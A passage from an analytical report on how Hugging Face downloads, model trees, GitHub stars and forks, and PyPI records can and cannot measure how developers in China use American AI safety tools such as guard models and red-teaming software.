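Smaller groups can also share a single download. HFMC's *HuggingFace Model Cache User Guideline* describes a tool that downloads a model through hf-mirror.com and then shares it with other computers on the same local network. If 30 people in a Beijing laboratory used it to share a guard model, only one of them would need to request the model from the mirror. If the mirror already had a copy and didn't check for a new version, Hugging Face would receive no requests from any of the 30.

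Companies outside China also share downloaded models internally. An American company with 200 machines has the same reason to avoid downloading a model 200 times, and Madduri recommends Dragonfly to companies everywhere. Internal sharing lowers the counts for both countries, so it distorts a comparison only if it is more common in one of them. It may be more common in China, where downloading from Hugging Face is harder, but nobody seems to have measured this.

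### Which way the errors run

Most of these effects make Chinese use look smaller than it is. The main exceptions are repeated requests and analysts' assumption that every user of a Chinese site is Chinese.

| What happens | Estimated number of users in China |
|---|---|
| A VPN or relay gives a request a foreign address | Too low |
| Many people share a relay's address, and the analyst counts each address once a day | Too low |
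| A mirror or company answers requests from its own copy | Too low |
| Developers use ModelScope or another Chinese site | Too low |
| Developers use a copy that someone else uploaded | Too low for the original tool |
| Failed downloads through a relay lead to new attempts | Too high, if the analyst uses raw requests |
| An analyst treats everyone on ModelScope or a mirror as Chinese | Too high |
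| An analyst adds ModelScope and Hugging Face totals | Too high |

The sizes of these errors are unknown and can change without warning. If hf-mirror.com were a relay and its operator turned it into a cache, a guard model's monthly download count could fall by thousands even if the number of users stayed the same.

Hugging Face's data could make the share of Chinese developers who use American tools look too high. Alibaba runs ModelScope, so developers in China can easily get Alibaba's models there. An American tool may be missing from ModelScope or available only as an old copy, which gives them more reason to download it from Hugging Face.

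Suppose 1,000 developers in China use Qwen3Guard and 200 others use Llama Guard. If 80 percent of the Qwen3Guard users and 25 percent of the Llama Guard users download from ModelScope, and the rest from Hugging Face, then Hugging Face has 200 Chinese users of Qwen3Guard and 150 of Llama Guard. Even with perfect location data, Hugging Face's figures would put the American tool's share at 43 percent, when it is really 17 percent. They would leave out some users of both tools, but a much larger share of Qwen3Guard's.

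Alibaba could help correct this by reporting how many people in China downloaded each guard model from ModelScope. If Alibaba and Meta published user numbers by country for their guard models on Hugging Face, Alibaba would need to include its ModelScope users too. Otherwise, the results would overstate how much Chinese developers rely on American tools.

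## What does a model tree show about who builds on a model?

Hugging Face displays a model's declared derivatives in a model tree on the model's page. The public can see which account published a derivative, but not who downloaded a model. If a company in Hangzhou publishes a model made from an American one, that is cross-border use by a named company. Trees are a good record of what people chose to publish and label, but they leave out private work and ordinary use, which probably make up most of the use of guard models.

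### How a tree is built

Hugging Face builds the tree from a label that uploaders supply. Each repository can have a model card, a text file with a block of structured labels at the top, and one of those labels is base_model. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains how it works:

1. The uploader enters the name of the model they started from in the base_model field, or several names if they combined models.
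2. Hugging Face infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantization. The uploader can also set this by hand.
3. The new model's page shows its parent, and visitors can search for all the models that name a given parent.

The guide mentions no check that the weights came from the named parent. Someone could presumably upload an unrelated model, name Llama Guard as its parent and have it appear in Llama Guard's tree.

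Many software libraries fill in labels automatically when they upload a model. A student who fine-tunes with a common library may therefore declare the parent model without thinking, while an engineer with custom training code has to remember to add that label.

The four relations in a model tree differ greatly as evidence of use. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) counted the models of each kind on Hugging Face in February 2026.

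| Relation | What the uploader did | Models | What it shows about use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Trained the model further on new data | 243,502 | Someone worked on the model and published the result |
| Adapter | Trained a small add-on and left the original weights alone | 270,177 | The same, usually with less computing power |
| Quantization | Stored the weights at lower precision | 124,908 | Someone wanted a cheaper format, or expected others to want it |
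| Merge | Combined several models | 14,455 | Someone used the model as an ingredient, perhaps a minor one |

Even within one relation, the work can vary a lot. A merge can be a hobbyist's quick blend of two chatbots or a model like NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B, which Wei and colleagues list as a merge because it has several parents, including an image model from Google and a language model from Alibaba. Those two have different structures, so NVIDIA can't simply have averaged their weights. It presumably joined them as separate parts.

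A quantized copy is better evidence of demand for a format than of work on the model. According to The AI Wire's summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report, the site had 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen had published only 54. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises publishers to put quantized versions in separate repositories and link them through base_model, so a maker who follows this advice adds to its own tree even if no one else has used the model.

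The type of relation also affects claims about countries. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on the mid-year report, reports that most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tunes, quantizations, format conversions or hardware adaptations of Chinese models. American organisations are therefore using Chinese models, but the chip maker AMD uploaded many of the converted versions, and Hugging Face sees such releases partly as a display of what the hardware can do. A count of the fine-tunes alone would be better evidence of how much American developers have worked on Chinese models.

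### One IBM model and its 146 derivatives

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied the trees of 1.86 million models. They collected each model's public labels and the text of about 1.25 million model cards, then linked every model to its declared parents.

The first example is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. Its tree contains the original model and 146 derivatives spread over several generations. IBM's model is the listed parent of only 18 derivatives, of which five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantizations. The other 128 derivatives all descend from two of the five fine-tunes.

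Most of the people in this tree therefore started from someone else's version of Granite. They may have chosen that version for what its maker had added, and some may have thought little about IBM's original. An analyst who searched only for models listed as direct derivatives of IBM's would find 18 and miss the other 128. The *Hugging Face Model Derivatives Explorer*, a public tool, counts direct and indirect derivatives separately and follows the links for up to ten rounds. Ten rounds are enough for Granite, but Laufer and colleagues found some models nearly 40 generations deep.

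The researchers also examined which traits models inherit, treating a model's labels, such as its licence, languages and task, as a kind of DNA. To compare two models, they turned each set of labels into a list of numbers, giving extra weight to terms that are rare on the site, and measured how similar the lists were. They looked only at fine-tunes, because adapters and quantized copies seldom have derivatives of their own.

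Models in the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did, but two fine-tunes of the same parent were usually more alike than either was to the parent. If labels changed at random from one generation to the next, each fine-tune should be closer to the parent than to the other fine-tune. So fine-tunes seem to change in the same direction, perhaps partly because popular libraries write similar labels for all of them. About 30 percent of derivatives have cards that are marked as automatically generated.

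Some of the changes bear on the search for users in a particular country. For languages, the study measures change as:

change = 1 − (languages listed by both models) / (languages listed by either model)

If a guard model lists English, French and German, and a fine-tune of it lists English and Chinese, they share one of the four languages listed between them, so the change is 0.75. Across Hugging Face, fine-tunes tend to list fewer languages than their parents and to move towards English. Laufer and colleagues found no comparable move towards Chinese, although more and more models come from China.

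An analyst looking for developers in China could reasonably start by searching an American guard model's tree for derivatives whose model cards list Chinese as a language. The search would also find developers in Singapore and Taiwan, and it would miss a company in Shanghai that screens English conversations. The rest of the card may not help much, because a derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's.

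Licences are an even weaker clue. About 15 percent of the 320,065 links in the study join models with different licences, and most of these changes are from restrictive licences to permissive ones. For example, models under Google's Gemma licence often have derivatives under Apache 2.0 or MIT, which drop Google's conditions. Laufer and colleagues point out that some of these changes may break the original terms. Searching by licence for undeclared Gemma derivatives would therefore miss many of them.

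### Recovering links from incomplete labels

Laufer and colleagues counted only the links that Hugging Face had on record. Wei and colleagues looked in several places for each model's parent:

1. They read the base_model tags, which they trusted most.
2. If a model had no such tag, they checked the settings that come with an adapter, which name the model it attaches to.
3. If that failed, they searched other fields taken from the model card.
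4. They removed empty entries, models that named themselves as their parent and links whose type was unclear.

The second step helps because an adapter needs its base model to run, so its settings may name the parent even when the model card doesn't. A full fine-tune runs on its own, so there is less need to record the parent. The method is therefore likely to recover more missing adapters than missing fine-tunes.

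The team found links for 750,495 of 2,556,240 models, or 29 percent. The remaining 1.8 million include models trained from scratch and derivatives whose makers named no parent anywhere, and the labels alone can't separate the two.

Wei and colleagues then asked whether developers build on a new model or keep building on its parent. Their Model Disruption Index covers the 90 days after a model's release:

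MDI = (X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

X is the number of later models that derive only from the new model, Z is the number that derive only from its parent, and Y is the number that derive from both, as a merged model can. The full formula also adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. If three later models build only on the new model, two only on its parent and one on both, the index is 1/6, or about 0.17. A score of 1 means that all later models derive only from the new model, and −1 means that they all derive only from its parent. The average for the 29,286 models that the team could score was −0.53.

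Like Lambert and Brand's download score, the index would give guard models unfairly low scores. Suppose a general model gains 980 derivatives in 90 days, while a guard model trained from it gains 20. The guard model scores −0.96, close to the minimum, even if no other guard model has ever gained as many as 20 derivatives in 90 days. Most of the developers who built the 980 derivatives wanted a chatbot, so few of them were choosing between the two models.

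### Why Qwen has 113,000, 151,448 or 300,000 derivatives

Published totals for Alibaba's Qwen family differ by more than a factor of two, and growth explains only part of the difference. In a March 2026 report, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, and more than 200,000 models when it included every model that tags Qwen.

In August, Hugging Face's mid-year report, as quoted by Constellation Research, put the number at 151,448. A day later, Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, Fortune (2026) reported. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's autumn report, gives more than 170,000.

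| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| March | Hugging Face | More than 113,000 |
| March | Hugging Face, including all models that tag Qwen | More than 200,000 |
| August | Hugging Face | 151,448 |
| August | Alibaba | More than 300,000 |
| November | Hugging Face | More than 170,000 |

Hugging Face doesn't explain what "tag" means here. The term may include labels for a model's architecture, the design of its network. In a dataset linked to *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025), the tags of one Alibaba model include "qwen2", the name of an architecture. A company could train a network of that design without using any of Alibaba's weights, and its model might still have the tag.

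Alibaba could have used a similar rule. In March the broad count was about 1.77 times the narrow one. The same ratio in August would give about 268,000, not far below 300,000. Alibaba may also have included models on ModelScope, but Fortune's article doesn't say how the company counted.

Hugging Face's narrow counts are fairly consistent with one another. According to the mid-year report, Qwen gained about 180 to 210 derivatives a day from January to July. The count rose from 151,448 in mid-August to just over 170,000 at the end of November, or about 170 a day. It rose faster from March to August, by about 250 a day, but the March figure may have been a few weeks old when Hugging Face published it.

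Lambert and Brand use much stricter rules because they want to measure work on prominent language models. They count a derivative only if its parent is one of the roughly 1,500 models they track and the derivative has more than five lifetime downloads. They also exclude copies in GGUF and in MLX, a format for Apple computers. Under these rules, Granite's 146 derivatives could shrink to five. The 13 quantized copies would not count if they were in those formats, nor would the 128 later descendants unless their own parents were on the list.

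Under Lambert and Brand's strict rules, Qwen accounted for 69 percent of new fine-tunes and adaptations in February 2026. The 113,000 Qwen derivatives that Hugging Face counts are only about 15 percent of the 750,495 models with a known parent in the data of Wei and colleagues. Either percentage could be quoted as Qwen's share of derivatives, but the lower one covers several years, including the time before Qwen was popular, and counts the many adapters for image generators, which Lambert and Brand leave out.

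Lambert and Brand's minimum of more than five downloads did not keep out the flood of spam uploads that distorted their data for June 2024, since a spammer only has to load each model a few times to pass it. They also date Qwen's first lead in new derivatives to that same month, but Meta was ahead again in the second half of the year, so some of Qwen's early lead may have been spam. Qwen's lead since 2025 has lasted much longer than one month and is much better supported.

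A few fake or careless uploads could have a larger effect on the count for a little-known safety tool. If a guard model has eight genuine derivatives, one person who uploads 30 test versions of a fine-tune would raise the total to 38. Counting the accounts that published derivatives, excluding the maker's own, would limit this problem and give a better estimate of how many developers have built on the tool.

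### Derivatives that no tree shows

Even large companies have left the base_model field empty. A Hugging Face employee, davanstrien, proposed filling it in for one of IBM's Granite models so that a tree would appear (*add base model metadata*), and made a similar proposal for an NVIDIA model (*Add base model metadata*). Both companies accepted. They had no obvious reason to hide the parent model, so the omissions were probably not deliberate.

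Prolific publishers of derivatives have left out the `base_model` field too. In *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, julien-c suggested the field to bartowski, a well-known publisher of quantized models. bartowski liked the result and promised to include the field from then on. A tree can therefore grow because people label their models better, even if the number of derivatives stays the same.

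Private derivatives leave a larger gap in model trees, because better labelling can't fill it. A model can appear in a public tree only if it is in a public repository, and companies that retrain an open model for a product often don't publish the new weights.

The American company Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reports that a developer found out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program on his own computer and reading the model's name in a request.

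Cursor then confirmed it. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, explains that they compared possible base models on coding knowledge and other tests and chose Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. They trained it further on a large dataset, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush thanks the Kimi K2.5 team.

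Cursor offered Composer 2 through its own product, so the model had no repository that could name its parent. Its successor, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists Cursor's editor as the place to get it. The research behind Composer 2 probably left more private derivatives, because the team also trained a smaller Qwen model with three different amounts of computing power to test its method.

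Kimi K2.5's download count would not have shown much either, because Cursor used a hosted copy. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's statement that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under a commercial partnership.

By contrast, the page for mlx-community's *Kimi-K2.5*, a conversion of the same model to the MLX format, lists Moonshot's model as the source. The page has its own model tree and showed 168,824 downloads in a month. Someone looking through model trees would find this conversion but not the American company's product, which took far more effort.

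A tree also doesn't show how much work went into a derivative. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model, and the rest went into Cursor's own training. If Cursor had published the weights and named the parent, the tree would have shown the same kind of link as it does for a fine-tune that took an afternoon.

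Composer 2 isn't a safety tool, but a company that retrained a foreign guard model for its own chatbot would leave as little trace. It would probably attract less attention too, because users rarely see which model screens their messages. Such companies may exist in both China and the United States without appearing in any model tree.

### Looking for a parent in the weights

If a derivative's weights are public but its maker named no parent, researchers can look for the parent in the weights. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only a little, while two models that different teams trained from scratch have unrelated weights. The table shows this with three invented weights instead of billions.

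| Model | Three of its weights | Distance from the possible parent |
|---|---|---|
| Possible parent | 0.50, −0.20, 0.80 | 0 |
| Suspected fine-tune | 0.51, −0.19, 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Unrelated model | −0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 1.33 |

Real methods are more elaborate. Wei and colleagues describe one by Wu and colleagues (2025) that makes a "fingerprint" of a language model by recording how its gradients respond to small disturbances. Gradients measure how much the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. Two models with similar fingerprints probably belong to the same family, so the method can suggest where an unlabelled model came from.

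Similarity alone doesn't show which model came first, though upload dates can help. It also may not show which member of a family is the parent, a particular problem for guard models. The original Llama Guard is a fine-tune of Llama 2, so an unlabelled Chinese guard model that resembles Llama Guard might have come from it or directly from Llama 2. To show that it came from Llama Guard, an analyst would have to find that it is clearly closer to Llama Guard than to Llama 2. Long retraining could make that difference harder to detect.

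Wei and colleagues don't give an error rate for the fingerprint method, and a search of the whole site would need a very low one. About 1.8 million models in their data have no known parent. Suppose 40 of them are undeclared derivatives of a particular guard model, and a test finds all 40 but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. The test would produce about 1,800 false matches, so about 2 percent of its matches would be right.

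The analyst could first discard every model whose layers differ in number or size from the guard model's. If 20,000 models remained, the same test would produce about 20 false matches along with the 40 real ones, and a person could check them all by hand. This filter would also discard any derivative whose maker had removed some layers to make it faster.

None of this works on weights that a company keeps private. Researchers with access to a product could send it prompts and compare its answers with another model's, but a guard model often returns little more than "safe" or "unsafe". Two guard models trained on similar examples might agree on nearly every prompt even if neither was built from the other.

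### Guard models and the models they are built on

If a Chinese developer trains a guard model from an American general model, the model tree shows use of the general model, not of an American safety tool. The developer may have written the risk categories and collected the examples without using anything from an American guard model. Only a derivative of an American guard model shows that someone has built on the safety tool. The table applies this distinction to a developer in China.

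| What the developer does | What Hugging Face's trees can show | Is it use of an American safety tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Trains Llama to be a guard model and publishes it | A derivative of Llama | No |
| Retrains Llama Guard and publishes the result | A derivative of Llama Guard | Yes |
| Publishes a quantized copy of Llama Guard | A derivative of Llama Guard | Perhaps, if someone runs it |
| Retrains Llama Guard and publishes only on ModelScope | Nothing | Yes |
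| Runs Llama Guard unchanged | Nothing | Yes |

Totals for a whole model family combine safety tools with other models. A count of all Llama's descendants could include Llama Guard, its derivatives and thousands of ordinary chatbots. Headlines about Chinese models overtaking American ones as a base for derivatives therefore don't show which country's safety tools developers prefer.

For some of its charts, *Economies of Open Intelligence* traces every model back to its earliest known ancestor. This method can hide cross-border use. Suppose an American company turns a Qwen model into a guard model, and a developer in Hangzhou fine-tunes that guard model for Chinese. The developer has adapted an American safety tool, but an analyst who traced the new model back to Qwen would record a Chinese developer using a Chinese model. For safety tools, it makes more sense to stop at the nearest ancestor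 that is itself a safety tool.

Developers can also use a safety tool to build a model that isn't a derivative of the tool. A company might have Llama Guard label a million conversations and then train its own small classifier on those labels. The classifier would contain none of Llama Guard's weights, so base_model would be the wrong place to mention it. Uploaders can list safety datasets in a separate field, which is also voluntary, and Hugging Face shows them on the model's page. If a Chinese guard model's page listed Anthropic's collection of attacks, that would be good evidence that the model's maker had used an American safety dataset.

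Most users probably run guard models without changing the weights. Llama Guard's users can change its risk categories without retraining it, so even a company with unusual rules may never make a derivative. Laufer and colleagues found that the most downloaded model in their data was the Falcons.ai classifier for sexual images, but the model with the most direct derivatives was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. People want an image generator to produce many styles, but they mostly want a classifier to work as it is.

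A guard model that suits its users may have fewer derivatives than one that doesn't. If an American guard model handled Chinese badly, developers in China might publish 20 fine-tunes to fix it. If the next version handled Chinese well, they might run it unmodified and publish none. Someone looking at its model tree could then conclude that Chinese developers had lost interest, when in fact more of them had begun to use it.

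## What do GitHub stars, forks and package installs add?

GitHub and PyPI publish some of the location data that Hugging Face keeps private. On GitHub, anyone can see which accounts starred or forked a repository, and some of their profiles include a location or an employer. PyPI's public records include a country code for package downloads. These records are most useful for red-teaming and evaluation software, which people usually get as code. They can show that particular developers in China have worked with an American tool, but they are a poor guide to how many have, because most GitHub profiles don't list a location and many developers in China install packages from mirrors rather than from PyPI.

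### Stars, forks and clones

A star bookmarks a project on GitHub. People also use stars to show appreciation, according to *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024). The paper cites earlier research that found no strong correlation between a project's stars and its downloads or installations.

People often make a fork, or linked copy, to propose a single change to a project. For example, a developer who finds a bug in PyRIT can't edit Microsoft's repository directly, so she forks it, fixes the bug in her copy and sends a pull request, which asks Microsoft to merge the fix. She then no longer needs the fork, and it may sit unchanged for years. *Fork Entropy* (2022) calls such copies "social" forks, and contrasts them with "hard" forks, which developers continue separately. Hard forks seem to be rare. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017)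 looked at forks of failed projects, where users had an obvious reason to continue with a copy. Few of the forks had become popular, and the paper concludes that most probably served only for pull requests or backups.

Cloning a repository, which copies it to someone's own machine, is one of the most common ways to get code to run, but it leaves no public record. According to GitHub's *Viewing traffic to a repository*, anyone with permission to change a repository's code can see its visitors and full clones from the past 14 days. The clone count excludes fetches, which update an existing copy.

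The sample data in GitHub's *REST API endpoints for repository traffic* show 173 clones by 128 unique users, with no names or countries. An owner who wants a history longer than two weeks has to save the figures at least that often. Adding up the unique users from each period would count anyone who returned in a later period more than once. The owner can also see the ten sites that sent the most visitors. If one of them were Zhihu, that would suggest interest in China, though only among readers of the page.

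### Suspected fake stars

Publishers can buy stars, so a high count may not even reflect attention. To measure this, He and colleagues built a program called StarScout and ran it on GitHub's public event records from July 2019 to December 2024. It looks for two patterns:

1. **Low activity.** An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again.
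2. **Lockstep.** At least 50 accounts star the same group of at least 10 repositories, with each repository getting stars from 25 or more of the accounts within 30 days.

StarScout flagged about 6 million suspected fake stars. Some were probably real, since a newcomer may star one project and then lose interest. Fake accounts also star popular projects as cover, without the project owners' involvement. The team therefore kept only repositories that met two conditions. In at least one month, the repository had to have more than 50 suspected stars, and these had to make up over half of that month's total. Suspected stars also had to make up more than 10 percent of its all-time total. This left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts.

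Nobody has a full list of fake stars, so the team tested these results in two indirect ways. StarScout found 81 percent of the repositories and 76 percent of the accounts in a known malware campaign. By January 2025, about 90 percent of the flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5 percent of a random sample. Among accounts, 57 percent of those flagged had disappeared, compared with 3.5 percent of a random sample. These results are good evidence that StarScout can find malware promoters, but weaker evidence about its accuracy on ordinary-looking software projects, most of which would still be online whether or not their owners had bought stars.

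The team sorted a sample of the surviving flagged repositories by hand and put 17 percent in a category for AI and language models, second only to spam and phishing at 23 percent. Many of the AI repositories held code for academic papers or start-up products. AI repositories also made up 25 of the 78 flagged repositories that had reached GitHub's Trending page, more than any other category. The paper avoids naming projects that aren't obviously malicious, because some may be innocent, so it doesn't show whether any safety tool had fake stars.

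Fake stars on a little-known safety tool could easily go undetected. StarScout flags a repository only if it has at least 50 suspected fake stars, so it would not flag a tool whose publisher bought 40. Those 40 stars could double the count of a specialised interpretability tool.

Forks are probably for sale too. About 7 percent of the accounts in suspected campaigns did nearly nothing but star and fork, and He and colleagues believe they may belong to merchants who sell both. Real people can also give stars for a reward, and the paper mentions that OceanBase, a database project, offered gifts for stars. Even if someone counting Chinese accounts correctly located everyone who starred for a gift, the count would not show who used the software.

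### Where the account's owner is

Most studies of GitHub geography start with the location field on an account's profile. Users can leave it blank or type anything, and *Art in Humanity's Code* (2026) gives "Tatooine" and "my basement" as examples.

The largest recent study, *Catch-Up and Come Home* (Varga, Kollányi and Wachs, 2026), used profiles from 2012 to 2026 to track developers moving between countries. It started with 44 million accounts and kept 10 million developers, or 23 percent, after removing bots, organisations and accounts without a usable location. The team matched places to countries with a list of 1.2 million different location entries. In a random check of 1,000 entries, the country was right for 97.6 percent of the entries and 99.7 percent of the users.

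This low error rate applies only to matching the place in a profile to a country. The audit could confirm that "Bangalore" was correctly matched to India, but not that the developer still lived there. Varga and colleagues note that people update their profiles some time after they move, if at all. If the student from Hangzhou never edited her profile after leaving California, she would still appear as an American user.

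Less careful matching can be far less accurate. *Reflection on Code Contributor Demographics and Collaboration Patterns in the Rust Community* (2025) found that about a third of the results from an automatic tool were inconsistent and needed correction by hand. For example, the tool had assigned both "Earth" and "UK" to the United States.

Coverage depends on which accounts a researcher studies. *The Geography of Open Source Software* (Wachs, Schueller and colleagues, 2021) covers only accounts with at least 100 commits (saved changes to code) over two years. *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (2026) covers people who give or receive money through GitHub. *pymatgen* (2026) describes a materials-science program and locates the people who contributed code to it.

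| Source | Accounts | Share with a location |
|---|---|---|
| *Art in Humanity's Code* | 154,832 accounts, one for each sampled repository | 14% |
| Varga and colleagues | 44 million accounts | 23% |
| Wachs and colleagues | 1.12 million highly active accounts | 52% |
| *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* | Users of GitHub's sponsorship scheme | 52% |
| *pymatgen* | 276 code contributors | 55% from profiles, 76% with listed affiliations |

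Active contributors seem easier to locate than GitHub users in general. Many people who fork a safety tool do nothing else with it, so the share of them who can be located is probably lower than for the tool's contributors.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) found in *Who is using AI to code?* that the locations people state closely match those from their IP addresses. This makes the stated locations more credible, but it doesn't help locate people who leave the field blank.

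Employers and email addresses can fill some of the gaps in location data. GitHub profiles have a company field, and each commit contains an email address. An address ending in .cn suggests a link to China, but searching only for .cn would miss popular Chinese email services such as qq.com. A Gmail address doesn't indicate a country, and a company address may identify only the employer, since a researcher in Beijing can have a microsoft.com address.

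These clues work better for some countries than for others. Wachs and colleagues located 38 percent of their Russian developers through email addresses, but 10 percent of their American ones. They warn that developers in different countries may also list employers at different rates. Using these clues locates more developers, but it can inflate a country's share just because its developers are easier to identify.

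Time zones and names are weaker evidence of location. *Geographic Diversity in Public Code Contributions* (Rossi and Zacchiroli, 2022) assigned each commit to a world region using its recorded time zone and its author's name. About 22 percent of commits from the 2020s had a time-zone offset of zero, often because of developers' software settings. China shares its time zone with Singapore, Taiwan and Western Australia. Names can reflect family history instead of residence. Of the 2019 authors with email addresses at leading American organisations, the method placed 12 percent in Central and South America.

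*The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Women's Contribution to Public Code* (2024) checked the countries it inferred for developers against their profile locations and found 88 percent accuracy among those it could place. A 12 percent error rate may be acceptable in a study of global trends, but it could make the result unreliable for a tool with only a few Chinese users.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) used a cruder method to study a very similar question in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They counted forks of repositories for American and Chinese models, and conclude that developers in each country adopted the other's models and that cumulative adoption was substantially higher in China. But they assigned each fork to a country by the hour of the day, counting forks made up to and including hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American.

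This rule counts forks made in 18 of the 24 hours as Chinese. If forks were spread evenly over the day, 75 percent would count as Chinese wherever the developers were. Assuming the hours are in UTC, as they are in GitHub's public event records, a fork made in New York at 10 a.m. or in London at 3 p.m. would count as Chinese. Jin and colleagues describe the rule as a time-zone proxy. It may pick up some changes in regional activity, but it can't be used to compare how many developers in each country adopted a model.

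### GitHub's own country figures

GitHub publishes country data in its Innovation Graph, but none of the figures are for individual repositories. The eight measures it lists are code pushes, developers, organisations, repositories, programming languages, licences, topics and collaboration between economies (roughly, countries or territories). They don't include stars, forks or clones.

GitHub's figures are quarterly and cover only public activity. GitHub reports a measure for an economy only if at least 100 developers there did the activity in that quarter, according to its *Methodology*. This threshold would hide most work on specialised safety tools.

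Two of the measures come closest to what the official in Washington wants. The topics measure in GitHub's *Innovation Graph* counts developers in each economy who pushed code to repositories with a given label. If enough people in China pushed code to repositories labelled "ai-safety", they would appear in the data. But they might all have been working on their own projects, and someone who ran an American tool without changing it wouldn't count. The collaboration measure covers pushes and pull requests to other people's repositories. It could show how much code developers in China contribute to American projects overall, but it combines safety tools with every other kind of software.

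### A fork with a company's work in it

One fork that a company's staff have developed for months is better evidence of uptake than hundreds of unchanged forks. The table compares two invented forks of PyRIT.

| | Idle fork | Fork developed by a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| Commits that the original lacks | 0 | 85 |
| Authors of those commits | None | Four people with the company's email addresses |
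| Period of work | None | Seven months |
| Changes | None | Attack prompts in Chinese and a connection to the company's chatbot |
| What an analyst can conclude | Someone copied the repository | Staff adapted the tool and probably ran it |

The analyst should count only the commits in a fork that are missing from Microsoft's original repository. A fork can look active because someone has updated it with Microsoft's latest changes, even if its owner has written nothing.

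*Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* gives the example of Google's fork of a program used to build Android apps. According to the fork's description, development was active and mainly internal to Google, though few companies describe their work so openly.

A company email address in a commit doesn't prove that the company uses the tool, because Git lets people enter any address and an employee might work on a fork as a hobby. Related changes by several colleagues during working hours would be more convincing, especially if the company's documentation mentioned the tool.

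An idle fork can still lead to evidence of use. If its owner sent a pull request, the discussion will be on the original repository's page. A developer in Shanghai who reports that PyRIT fails on a particular model and submits a fix has almost certainly run the tool.

Counting forks also misses copies that people make without GitHub's fork button. A company could clone PyRIT and upload it to a new repository or to a Chinese code-hosting site. *Forking Without Clicking* (2020) points out that earlier studies relied on GitHub's labels to identify forks. Researchers can find some unlabelled copies by looking for repositories that share commits, but a company's private copy would remain hidden.

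### What 300 locations reveal about 1,000 forks

Suppose an American red-teaming tool has 1,000 forks, each with a different owner. Of these owners, 300 state a location, and 60 of the 300 are in China. It is tempting to report that 20 percent of the forks are Chinese. But nobody knows where the other 700 owners are, and the true share depends on them:

Chinese share = (60 + m) / 1,000

Here m is the number of owners in China among the 700 without a location.

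| Owners without a location who are in China | m | Chinese share of all forks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6% |
| One in five, as among the known locations | 140 | 20% |
| Half | 350 | 41% |
| All | 700 | 76% |

Even if every stated location is correct, the share in China could be anywhere from 6 to 76 percent. The 20 percent figure also requires assuming that people who leave the field blank are as likely to be in China as people who fill it in.

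There are good reasons to doubt that developers in China state a location as often as others do. Varga and colleagues explain that developers use GitHub profiles as portfolios for employers and recruiters, a practice that may be more common in some countries than in others. Developers in China might also prefer not to link their location or employer to an American security tool. If they were half as likely as others to state a location, the same data would imply a Chinese share of 33 percent. The share would be 50 percent if they were a quarter as likely, and 11 percent if they were twice as likely.

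These 300 people chose to state a location, so they aren't a random sample, and a conventional margin of error would make the 20 percent look much more reliable than it is. That margin would be about 4.5 percentage points either way, or roughly 15 to 25 percent. With 10,000 forks and the same proportions, the conventional margin would shrink, but the possible range would still be 6 to 76 percent.

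The only way to narrow the range without further assumptions is to locate more people. For *pymatgen*, affiliations on the project's team page gave the country of 57 of the 124 contributors whose profiles had none. Suppose an analyst used employers and email addresses to locate another 300 of the 700 unlocated fork owners and found that 90 were in China. Then 150 of the 600 owners with known locations would be in China and 400 would still be unlocated, so China's share of all 1,000 would be between 15 and 55 percent.

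Looking only at forks that contain new work may be more useful. People who contribute more are often easier to locate. In *pymatgen*, the 76 percent of contributors whose country was known had written 95 percent of the accepted changes. If 50 of the 1,000 forks had new commits, and the analyst located 40 of their owners, including 10 in China, the Chinese share of these forks would be between 20 and 40 percent. This range is much narrower, and it concerns people who have adapted the tool.

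### Package installs by country

PyPI comes closer than GitHub to giving the figure the official wants, because anyone can look up a package's downloads from China. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains that PyPI sends its download logs to a public dataset on Google BigQuery, a service for searching large tables. Each download has its own row, with fields such as the time, package, version and installer (the program that fetched it).

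The table also has a country_code field, as a user confirmed in *How to get download stats of Python package from different countries?*. In *PyPI downloads statistics and continuous integration*, someone who regularly analyses the data suggests using another field, details.ci, to separate installs by automated tests from those by real users.

Analysts who use a simplified copy may lose this option. The daily table described in MotherDuck's *PyPi Data* has a column for country but none for installer or automated tests. Ibis' *Better PyPI stats with Python* uses a table that groups downloads by both installer and country.

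PyPI doesn't show download counts on its pages, partly because it considers them highly inaccurate. According to the guide, the cache in pip, the standard installer, lowers the counts, while scripts can inflate them. Mirrors can raise or lower them.

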